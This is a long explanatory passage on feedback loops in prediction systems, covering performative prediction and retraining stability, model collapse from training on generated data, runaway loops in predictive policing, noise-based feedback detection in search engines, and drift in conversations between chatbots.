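Hardt's rule belongs to a more general theory, performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced and named. They describe people's response with a distribution map, which assigns to each model the distribution of data that results from deploying it. In the notation of interventions, that distribution is P(data | do(deploy the model)).

As with forecasts, a performatively stable model is the best one for the data it causes, while a performatively optimal model scores best once its effect on the data is counted. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ, and the same example works with videos. Suppose that without feedback, viewers finish 60% of comedies and 40% of documentaries. If a model predicts that they will finish 50% + θ of comedies and 50% − θ of documentaries, the true rates become 60% + 0.25θ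 and 40% − 0.25θ.

Retraining leads to the stable model, which has θ = 10% / 0.75, or 13.3%. It predicts that viewers will finish 63.3% of comedies, and they do. The optimal model under squared error, which retraining does not reach, has θ = 10% / 0.5, or 20%. It predicts 70%, but viewers finish 65%. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.230 compared with 0.232 for the stable model, because it makes viewers slightly more predictable. A newspaper could reduce its prediction error in the same way by announcing that a bank run was certain.

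Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people respond weakly enough. Their condition depends on three numbers, for which they use Greek letters that have other meanings here:

- The sensitivity *s* limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
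- The smoothness *m* limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit.
- The curvature *c* is the least that the loss bends upwards as the parameters vary.

One retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most *sm/c*. If this is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point. For the squared error on one video, *m* and *c* are both 2, so the condition holds when β is between −1 and 1. A penalty of δ raises the curvature *c* to 2(1 + δ), which is why Hardt's rule can converge for larger values of β.

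Retraining may never settle if the loss has no curvature, even when the data respond only slightly to the model. Suppose the loss is yθ, where θ must lie between −1 and 1 and y = 0.01θ. If y is positive, the loss is lowest at θ = −1, which makes y negative. The loss is then lowest at θ = 1, which makes y positive again. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever from any starting θ except 0.

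Data that the model can't influence also help. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that if at least a share *u* of the data is unaffected by the model, the factor *sm/c* is multiplied by 1 − *u*. Suppose the platform with β = 1.2 shows videos in random order to some visitors, who supply 40% of its data. Without a penalty, its rule becomes f' = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (1 + 1.2f) = 1 + 0.72f, which settles at about 3.6 minutes instead of growing without limit.

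### Stability for a mixture of models

All these conditions exclude responses that jump. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, so a tiny change in the prediction can make a large difference to a pupil. As an extreme case, suppose a pupil gets help only if the prediction is at most 50%, and graduates if and only if they get help. Then no prediction is stable, and a model retrained only on the latest year's data alternates between predicting 0% and 100%.

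If the school retrains on all the years so far, the predictions instead run 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, ..., approaching 50%. This is an instance of a more general result. Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that any algorithm with no regret relative to the best single model reaches stability, whatever the distribution map.

The stable object is a mixture that uses each of the T models deployed so far with probability 1/T. The latest model may not be stable by itself. On the data that these T models cause, no single model would beat the mixture's expected loss by more than the algorithm's total regret divided by T. For losses with enough curvature, this bound shrinks roughly as (log T) / T.

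This is probably as much as anyone could hope for without further conditions. A single stable model may not exist, and Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding one can be PPAD-hard even when the response has no jumps. (PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding an equilibrium in a game.)

But a stable mixture, like a stable forecast, can score badly. Farina and Perdomo note that in some cases the stable solution has the highest loss of any solution.

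The result also assumes that the possible models form a bounded set. Suppose the platform can't predict more than 60 minutes. With β = 1.2 and no penalty, retraining on the latest data raises the prediction to 60 within 15 rounds, where the limit stops it from rising further. Visitors then watch for 73 minutes, and 60 is the permitted prediction closest to this, so the model is stable. Retraining on all past data would also reach 60, but only after more than 200,000 rounds.

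### Viewers with habits

A distribution map gives the same data for a model no matter when the platform deploys it. This is wrong if viewers form habits, because their viewing then also depends on what earlier models showed them. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next data from the current data and model.

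One of their examples becomes, for the video platform,

viewing = 1 + 0.6 × previous viewing + 0.6 × prediction.

When the model predicts 1 minute, visitors watch for 2.2 minutes if they watched for 1 minute in the previous round, but 3.4 minutes if they watched for 3. The model alone therefore doesn't satisfy the Markov assumption, although the model and the present viewing together do.

If the platform changed its prediction for a single round, it would measure an effect of 0.6 and expect retraining to settle. But without a penalty, each new prediction equals the previous viewing, so the effects of the prediction and of previous viewing add up. The rule becomes f' = 1 + 1.2f, and the predictions grow without limit. If the platform instead kept one model until habits had settled, viewing would be (1 + 0.6f) / 0.4 = 2.5 + 1.5f. The measured effect of a prediction is therefore 0.6, 1.2 or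 1.5, depending on how long each model stays in use and how viewing has changed in the meantime.

If 0.6 is replaced by *h*, retraining here converges only when *h* is below 1/2, although the condition for a world without memory would allow any *h* below 1. Brown and colleagues prove that in general the sensitivity must be below 1 / (1 + *m/c*), where the sensitivity now also limits how strongly the data depend on their own past.

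Waiting for habits to settle before each retraining doesn't relax this limit in the example. For *h* = 0.4, both schedules converge to 5 minutes. Each retraining cuts the distance to that value by 20% if the company retrains every round, and by a third if it waits. Waiting therefore needs fewer retrainings but takes longer, which may suit a company whose main cost is computing.

Brown and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who change their details to get better credit scores. Three groups began with identical data on 18,357 people, but one reacted to the current model, one to the previous model, and one to the model before that. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest. Retraining only every third round reduced the difference slightly, to 2.09%.

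Farina and Perdomo extend their result to worlds with memory, again without assuming anything about how people respond. Their guarantee compares the deployed models with a fixed model on the data from the actual history. It doesn't account for the different habits viewers would have formed if the platform had used the fixed model from the start.

How long a platform would have to wait depends on the case. Traffic may adjust to a new navigation system within hours. In an example from Li and Wai's *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021), a loan applicant may take months to build up a credit history. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, who surveyed the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), know of no real-world dataset that shows how data change under many different models. Researchers either invent the data or add an invented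 response to real records. They can therefore state exactly where retraining becomes unstable, but not how close an actual platform is to that point.

### A language model trained on its own text

Hardt applies the same recursion to language models. Suppose a share *r* of each new training set is human text and the rest comes from the previous model. For a given context, let P* be the probability that a person would write a certain word next, and P the previous model's probability. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the next model's probability is

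P' = rP* + (1 − r)P.

If *r* is 0.1, people use the word 10% of the time and the first model uses it 50% of the time, then the next two models use it 46% and 42.4% of the time. The error shrinks by a tenth with each generation. The feedback strength is 1 − *r*, which can't exceed 1 because the shares of human and generated text add up to 1, so this loop can't run away as the recommender's can. With no human text, the feedback strength is exactly 1, and each model is a perfect copy of the last.

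Real training sets are finite, so every copy contains random errors, and without human text nothing corrects them. Suppose you draw 100 samples from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, discard the samples and repeat with the new curve. Each fitted curve is centred on the samples' average, which is a little closer to the samples than the true centre is, so its spread is too small on average. For *n* samples, the expected variance is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true one, a result restated in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026). With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, so it halves in 69 rounds and drops below 1% of its original value after 459.

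The centre drifts too. After enough rounds, the curve is a narrow spike whose position varies as much as a single draw from the original curve. Dividing by 99 instead of 100, the usual correction for bias in the variance, wouldn't prevent the collapse. It would keep the expected variance constant, but only because a few runs would end up with enormous variances. A typical run would still lose about 1% of its variance each round.

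Rare events can disappear much faster. A phrase that appears in one in 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 1,000. If it is absent, a model that matches the observed frequencies will never produce it, and neither will any successor trained only on that model's output. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a model that converges to repetitive, high-probability text.

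According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that training models on unselected generated content made rare events vanish and narrowed the models' behaviour, and they called the defects irreversible. The standard term for such degradation is now "model collapse". *Context Collapse* also relays the objection that many of the more alarming results depend on unrealistic training setups.

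### How much human text is enough

One such setup discards all earlier data in each generation. Turgeman and Tirer report that several groups have found a much milder result when developers add new data to the old, because the original human data stay in the pool. In their own bell-curve model, the expected squared error of the estimated centre never exceeds twice its initial value, even if all the added data are generated. In a simulation that began with 20 real data points and added 10 generated ones per round, this error rose by 74% and then levelled off.

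Turgeman and Tirer mainly study a pool that also receives some new real data, which the developers can't distinguish from the generated data. Whether the estimates converge to the truth depends on the real share of each new batch times that batch's share of the whole pool. They converge if and only if the sum of these products over the rounds grows without limit. Any constant real share is enough, however small. With batches of equal size, the real share can fall towards zero, provided it falls as slowly as 1 / log t, where t is the number of rounds. If it falls as fast as 1 / √t, the error never disappears. Hardt derives the same criterion for language models with unlimited data, so the criterion doesn't depend on the bell curve.

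Convergence can be far too slow to be useful, though. As long as less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, as it would with real data alone. When more than half is generated, the error falls more slowly. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data if 10% of each batch is real, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if only 1% is.

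Keeping all the old data protects the original human data, but it also preserves the output of early, poor models. In Hardt's formula with 10% human text, training each model only on the latest mixture halves the distance from human text in about seven generations. If developers keep everything, halving the distance takes roughly 1,000 times as many generations as they have already completed.

Identifying generated data helps most in the slow case. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulated setting, a million points, 10% of them real, give about as good an estimate of the centre as 100 real points would. Discarding the generated points would leave about 100,000 real ones.

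Turgeman and Tirer tested these ideas on a model that generates small images, trained repeatedly on a mixture of real images and its own. With any constant share of real images, quality in every round was better than at the start, and more real images gave better results. Without real images, quality never improved, but it didn't deteriorate without limit. Contrary to the theory, quality eventually stopped improving when most of the new training images were generated. Turgeman and Tirer think this may be due to their simple model and training method.

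Other papers sound much less reassuring. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving with more data. This could happen if, for example, the generated text always comes from the same flawed model. If that model supplies 0.1% of the data, the fit stays 0.1% of the way towards the model's errors however much data developers collect. In the loop that Hardt and Turgeman and Tirer study, the generator instead improves along with its successors. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that the outcome also depends on the quality of the first model and on how fast the training set grows.

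Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Turgeman and Tirer say that a model has avoided collapse if its error eventually goes to zero. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) says that a model has collapsed if it does much worse than it would with the same amount of real data. A model trained on the pool of a million points with 10% real data has avoided collapse by the first definition, since its error is still falling, but has collapsed by the second, because the pool is worth about 100 real points instead of a million.

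## Patrol allocation and a search engine: whether predictions shape the data

A recommender that stops showing a video gets no new data about it. Predictive policing can have the same problem. A program forecasts where crime is likely, police patrol those places, and the incidents they record there become data for the next forecast. A search engine can also have this problem if it features some results and then learns from what people click. Anyone who wants to learn about crime or users' interests from such data has to know how much of it the system produced.

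### Patrols that follow the records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study a very simple model of patrol allocation. One officer patrols two districts, and the forecaster is an urn with one ball for every recorded incident, coloured by district. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district it stands for. If the officer discovers an incident, he or she adds another ball of that colour. Incidents in the other district that day add no balls.

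Suppose a patrol discovers an incident with probability 10% in the north and 11% in the south, and the urn starts with one ball for each. The first new record comes from the south with probability 0.11 / 0.21 = 52%. If it happens to come from the north instead, the officer now goes north two days in three, and the next record comes from the north with probability

(2 × 0.10) / (2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.11) = 65%.

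After another northern record, this rises to 73%. About 22% of the time, the first three records all come from the north, and the officer then spends four days in five there, in the district with less crime.

In the long run, the south wins anyway. If x is the north's share of the balls, the next record comes from the north with probability

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)),

which is below x unless x is 0 or 1. Those two values are the only fixed points, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the north's share tends to 0 with probability 1. Their own standard is that patrols should be in proportion to crime, which would give the north 48%.

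If both districts have the same rate, the probability equals x for every x, so any split stays the same on average. The share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution that depends on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball for each district, every final split is equally likely.

The runaway can be very slow, though. In this urn, the ratio of southern to northern records doubles only when the northern records have grown about a thousandfold, so early luck matters more than the difference in crime for a long time. Programs that forget old records move faster. Suppose the department splits each month's patrols in proportion to the previous month's records alone. Ignoring chance variation,

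next ratio of south to north = 1.1 × present ratio.

If patrols start evenly split, the south gets 72% of them after ten months and 91% after two years. The logarithm of the patrol ratio follows the same rule as the town fair example, with a feedback strength of exactly 1, so the ratio never settles.

Actual programs are more elaborate. PredPol, a widely used American one, divides a city into small squares and forecasts the crime rate in each as

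μ + the sum of θω × e^(−ω × time since the incident) over past incidents.

Here μ is the square's usual rate of incidents, θ is how many further incidents each incident is expected to trigger, and ω is how fast this effect fades. The formula comes from the study of earthquakes and aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays an objection to the comparison: seismographs are everywhere, so they record an earthquake wherever it happens, but police aren't everywhere.

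### Weighting each record by the chance of making it

On any given day, the chance that the officer records an incident in the north is

P(patrol goes north) × P(incident | patrol goes north).

Only the second factor is about crime. The forecaster's output sets the first, so the forecaster is wrong to condition on recorded crime as if recording did not depend on that output.

Dividing by the first factor, the patrol share, corrects the records. Suppose the officer spends 800 of 1,000 days in the north and records 80 incidents there, then spends the other 200 in the south and records 22. Going by the raw records, the north has 78% of the crime. Dividing by the patrol shares gives 80 / 0.8 = 100 and 22 / 0.2 = 110, the correct ratio of 10 to 11. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

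Ensign and colleagues get the same ratio by discarding records. They keep each one with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol would have gone to the other district, which leaves an average of 16 northern records and 17.6 southern ones. The method only filters the forecasting program's input, so a police department could use it without changing the program, but in this case it discards two thirds of the records.

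They tested the repair on two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Without the repair, the urn model sent every patrol there, and with it, the area's share came close to the target. They also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol's own formula. The unrepaired forecasts varied widely from run to run, while the repaired ones were still noisy but stayed around the right value.

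The weights work only if every district has some chance of a patrol. Ensign and colleagues' simulated officer meets this condition by choosing districts at random. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) describes a large American jurisdiction where PredPol instead selects the 24 squares with the highest forecasts in each police district for every shift. If police recorded incidents only in those squares, no weight could make up for the missing records from the rest. A very small chance of a patrol is also a problem, because a single record from a district that gets 1% of the patrols counts as 100.

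Residents also report crimes, and their reports don't depend on where the officer went. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, and reports match the true crime rates, the north's share in the example settles at 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. The first of the two Oakland areas would get about 60%, compared with the correct 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove all of the error, but they remove most of it in these examples.

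Reports may not match the true crime rates, however. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, based on Bogotá, whose forecasts used only crimes reported by victims. Districts where victims reported less got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their actual crime rates. Weighting by patrols can't correct this, because the records are missing due to victims not reporting crimes, rather than where police patrolled.

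### What the Oakland simulation could show

Ensign and colleagues built on *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared Oakland's police records of drug crime with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

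The forecasts in this result reproduced a pattern already in the records. No patrols followed them, so there was no loop. Lum and Isaac then added one by raising the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and feeding the extra crimes into later forecasts. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had targeted.

The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would follow if patrols found that many extra crimes, but not whether they do. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study used no predictions from an actual deployment. PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum and Isaac chose drugs because the health survey measured drug use without relying on police data.

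Critics objected that the estimates placed drug users at home, though people don't always take drugs there. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors, often at home, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. Lum adds that the loop would distort even records that started out representative. This is correct given the 20% rule, but the argument then depends entirely on that rule.

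### Evidence from actual patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses a randomised trial in Los Angeles, in which PredPol's founders took part, for racial bias. Each day, officers in three divisions received a map of 20 squares to patrol, randomly assigned to be either the algorithm's map or a human analyst's. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. The algorithm's squares had about twice as many arrests, but they also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

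The trial could hardly have detected a feedback loop. The algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report themselves. The two kinds of map also alternated from day to day in the same divisions, so an incident recorded on any day could later be used in making both. Any bias that built up in the shared records would have affected the analysts' maps too. Brantingham and colleagues note that the trial can't show whether arrests were biased to begin with, and that programs using arrests or crimes that officers have discretion over might give worse results.

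On 20 November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, and officers began to receive a different set of squares. The program kept calculating the old set but sent it to no one. Jabri could therefore make a better comparison, between squares from the old forecast that officers saw and squares from it that they did not see.

Sending a square to officers reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, compared with an average of 9.3. Reports of gunfire roughly doubled, rising by a little over 0.5 per 1,000. Traffic incidents also seemed to rise, but the increase was only marginally significant. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing to report shots when police are nearby, or that officers may hear the shots themselves.

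Gunfire reports were one of the inputs to the forecast, so this is field evidence of the loop that Lum and Isaac had assumed. But most of the other inputs were types of crime that fell, and they fell by more. In this jurisdiction, a patrol therefore probably lowered the next forecast for a square on balance. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the program uses. There was no record of where officers went, so the estimates measure the effect of sending the forecast, whether or not anyone followed it.

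Although crime fell, Black and white people were not treated equally. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the patrolled squares and those around them, but arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion.

The urn model leaves out deterrence, because it holds the true rates fixed. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) cites a study of patrol cars in Dallas by Weisburd, in which a 10% cut in police presence raised crime by 7%. If that relation held at every level of policing, doubling the patrols in a district would raise discovered incidents by only about 28%, since there would be less crime to discover. The monthly rule for the two districts would become

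next ratio = 1.1 × (present ratio)^0.36.

The south's share of the patrols would then settle at about 54% instead of growing towards 100%. Deterrence this strong would stop the runaway growth but would not make the records accurate. The south would appear to have about 16% more crime than the north, not 10%.

Because a police department has to send its officers somewhere, it may also be better to compare a forecasting program with other ways of allocating them than with a perfect allocation. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with PredPol and with traditional hotspot policing, which sends officers wherever past crime was highest. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol was fairer on average and more accurate over this period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer one. In some cases the bias sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods,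 the opposite of the pattern in Oakland.

Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation by Chapman and colleagues in which crime was spread evenly at random. PredPol still produced hotspots within 48 days, but none formed when discovered crimes were not fed back into the system. This resembles the urn with equal rates, where chance in the early draws determines the split.

Better field evidence would require records of where police went, and few departments seem to have them. Of the 38 agencies in an analysis published by Gizmodo, only one supplied more than a few days of data on when officers were in the predicted squares.

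### Adding noise to find the loop

A search engine's owner can usually record everything the engine displayed, but may not know all the ways a prediction affects later ones. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether a search result is news and has learned that news gets many clicks. If the engine features the results that the classifier rates as news, those results get more clicks, which makes them look even more like news.

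A popular search result that scores highly today would probably score highly tomorrow even without feedback. Today's and tomorrow's predictions are almost always strongly correlated, so the correlation doesn't show whether today's predictions influence tomorrow's. Estimates from successive retrainings can be wrong for a similar reason.

Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between tomorrow's prediction and what it would have been if the engine had never published today's. Nobody can observe both. Engineers could switch the classifier off for some results, but other software may depend on it. Wager and colleagues therefore add a small random number ν to each prediction before the engine uses it, then check whether the next predictions respond. If β is the feedback strength from today's published prediction to tomorrow's, the estimate is

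β̂ = Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν).

This is the slope of a regression of the next predictions on the noise. The noise comes from a random number generator, so it has no common cause with anything else and can affect the next prediction only through a feedback loop. It is an instrumental variable, as one seller's costs were for the two pricing programs, but here the engineers create it themselves. They also don't need to know which route the feedback takes.

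For n predictions, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

(spread of the next predictions) / (spread of the noise × √n),

where spread means standard deviation. Suppose there are 100,000 predictions, measured in log odds, with a spread of 2, and the noise has a spread of 0.1. The standard error is then 0.063, too large to detect a β of 0.05.

But most of that spread is predictable, because popular results usually stay popular. Wager and colleagues first subtract the value they expect tomorrow, given today's prediction before the noise is added. If this reduces the spread from 2 to 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.016, an improvement that would otherwise require 16 times as much data.

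The method extends to feedback whose strength depends on the value of the prediction. It can detect only differences, though, so it would miss the effect if publishing predictions raised all of tomorrow's predictions by the same amount. It also assumes that a prediction affects only the next prediction for the same result, so it could miss a loop that takes months to appear, or one in which featuring a result takes clicks away from its neighbours.

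Wager and colleagues piloted their method on historical logs from a classifier in a working search engine, to which they added artificial feedback. About half a dozen rules raised some of a result's features after a positive prediction. With around 50,000 data points, five simulated periods and noise of 0.1, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, although the rules did not fit its assumptions exactly. The researchers had, however, specified in advance where to expect a jump. The average feedback was well within the classifier's ordinary error, so they saw the method mainly as an early warning in case later changes strengthened the loop.

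### What the noise costs

Noise makes the published predictions slightly worse. In an appendix, Wager and colleagues compare this cost with that of ignoring the feedback. If E is the average squared prediction, the expected squared errors are

ignoring the feedback: β² × E

estimating and correcting it: Var(β̂) × E + Var(ν).

More noise gives a better estimate of β but increases the last term. In the example with a remaining spread of 0.5, suppose E is 4 and β is 0.05. Ignoring the feedback gives a loss of 0.010, while correcting it with noise of 0.1 gives a slightly higher loss of 0.011. The best noise level here is 0.056, which reduces the loss to 0.006. At that level, correcting the feedback gives a lower loss than ignoring it whenever β is above about 0.04. If the engineers only want to know whether a loop exists, they can add the noise for a short time and then stop.

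Users may notice larger disturbances. In its investigation of Google, the European Commission relied partly on an experiment that rearranged results on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The experiment had to stop after one week because of its effect on quality.

Police departments could use the same method by adding random variation to their forecasts, so that whether a square near the cut-off gets a patrol depends partly on chance. This would let them measure how patrols affect later records. It would also give more squares some chance of a patrol, which the weighting method requires. But residents might get a patrol they don't need or miss one they do.

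### How strongly a ranking moves its users

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran a live experiment on Google and Bing without the companies' help. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that sometimes rearranged search results before the page appeared. For each new search, the extension chose and applied a random arrangement in about 40 milliseconds. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

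Google's top result normally got 43% of the clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and to about 16% when the extension swapped it with the third. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when swapped with the third. On the small share of searches where Google displayed a box of shopping offers, moving the top result down one place and displaying the box and advertisements cut that result's clicks by a combined 66%.

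These figures measure what the researchers call performative power, the largest average change in users' behaviour that a platform can cause with a given set of actions. The experiment could make only a few small rearrangements, so the results give a lower limit on Google's power. *Performative Power* (2022) introduced the measure and applied it to earlier data on search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of about 21%. That estimate came from observational data, whereas the browser experiment randomised the order.

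The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so they may not represent search users in general. The European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place move in the United Kingdom, which makes the size of the Google result more credible. The Bing result was larger, but it came from only about 600 searches.

The experiment measured how much the ranking affects clicks, but not how much clicks affect the next ranking. A search engine can make that second effect small by correcting for position. Without such a correction, clicks would be a poor guide to relevance. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average in every arrangement, so if an engine ranked results by raw clicks, its data would confirm nearly any of these orders. But Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension put them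 there, which suggests that Google had a good reason to rank it first.

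## Long conversations between chatbots, and between a chatbot and a user

A search ranking affects its future inputs through people's clicks. When two chatbots talk to each other, the loop is more direct, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. Anthropic set up two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 to talk to each other, with no task beyond prompts such as "You have complete freedom". It reported the results in the model's 2025 system card, a document describing its tests of the model.

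In at least 90% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own nature. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

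The same drift occurred within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role. But when the copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual content appeared. The drift therefore depended partly on their having to continue the conversation.

### Newer models end up elsewhere

Conversations between copies of later Claude models end in different ways. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 ended in spiritual bliss, but none did for models from the 4.5 generation onwards. With Opus 4.6, 57% dwindled to exchanges of single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of these tests, reports 200 conversations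 per model.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, November 2026) reported a similar experiment on seven models from several companies, with 60 messages per conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach it.

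Anthropic says the state disappeared in the generation of models that includes Sonnet 4.5. The two results may reflect different criteria. Anthropic describes long runs of capital-letter affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 itself judge whether a conversation had become meditative or symbolic. In their prompt, they also invited the models to explore any topic "that calls to you", which may have encouraged this kind of talk.

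They then put finished conversations in the context, followed by questions from a safety test. Every model that had room to improve gave more safe answers, though the gain for GPT-4.1 nano was marginal. Gains were larger with conversations that ended in bliss, but those conversations mostly came from different models than the others did. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash harder to misuse, so the spiritual content may have mattered little.

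### Twenty turns of debate

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) measured where conversations end up. They had pairs of models debate 20 topics, such as free college and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. They instructed one speaker to support the proposal and the other to oppose it. The speakers were copies of one model in some debates and different models in others.

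A program converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar content and wording lie close together. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for each topic, which leaves mainly differences in how the models write and argue. A model's end region is the set of its last replies across the topics in debates with a copy of itself.

Debates between copies started close together for all the models and then moved apart. To measure how separate the end regions are, Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest rival, and divide it by the spread of the model's own end points. The scores run from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and they read any score above 1 as separation. But this score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points equals

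spread of the first + spread of the second + squared distance between their centres.

Two identical regions would therefore score 2. The distance between their centres is better evidence that the regions differ. For every model, the square of this distance, calculated from the published figures, is at least five times what chance differences among 20 independent debates would produce. So the regions differ, though they may overlap. Selected debates also ended in similar regions when Ko and Geiping repeated them, and models without assigned sides still moved apart.

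When two different models debated, their end points were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping measure how far a model moves towards its partner on a scale where 0 is the model's own usual end point and 1 is the partner's. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, by 0.67 on average, and Claude Haiku moved least, by 0.27. Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash moved towards Haiku by about 0.5 more than Haiku moved towards them, but Haiku and Qwen 3.5 moved towards each other by almost the same amount. Models also moved sideways, off the line between the two end points, by around 0.8 on the same scale, so they did not simply compromise.

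Some of the measured pull could come from chance. If a model's debate with its own copy happens to end unusually far from the partner's end point, almost any other debate by that model will seem to have moved towards the partner. A change in habits is harder to explain by chance. Haiku comments on the conversation itself far more than the other models do, and its partners began to do so more often.

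The debates did not generally make opinions more extreme. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions when they debated other models, while Grok stayed strongly supportive.

### Paraphrases that alternate, and why conversations differ

In a simpler loop, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025, *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The texts settled into a two-step cycle, in which each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier more than the one just before it.

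Wang and colleagues score this two-round cycle from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every version exactly repeats the one from two rounds earlier. In English, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and GPT-4o mini 0.83. The cycle persisted when they switched between four prompts or four models, and similar cycles appeared when models repeatedly polished a text or translated it back and forth. They attribute the cycles to the tasks being reversible: if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. The instruction to reword the text also discourages the model from repeating it unchanged, which probably explains why the process alternates between versions instead of settling on one. In each round they kept the most likely of ten candidates, which may have strengthened the pattern.

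With a fixed model and prompt, earlier versions of the text can affect the next one only through the latest version, so this process is Markov, with the latest text as its state.

In a conversation, the latest message is not enough. Anthropic tested this, in effect, by having a user send Mythos Preview nothing but "hi", over and over. If only the last message mattered, every reply would have come from the same distribution. Instead, the model spent about seven turns puzzling over the repetition, then told increasingly elaborate stories for 50 to 100 turns, and finally shrank its replies to an emoji or a "hi". The user's messages never changed, so the drift must have come from the growing transcript, including the model's own text. (Errors build up in a similar way when a model reads its own earlier mistakes.)

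A Markov description of a conversation therefore needs the whole transcript as its state, along with each speaker's instructions, whose turn it is and any hidden reasoning that carries over. This state gets longer every turn, so it never repeats, and the conversation can't literally reach a fixed point or a cycle. Only a summary, such as the conversation's topic or its position in Ko and Geiping's 384 numbers, can settle. Such a summary usually doesn't satisfy the Markov assumption, because two debates with similar last replies can continue differently.

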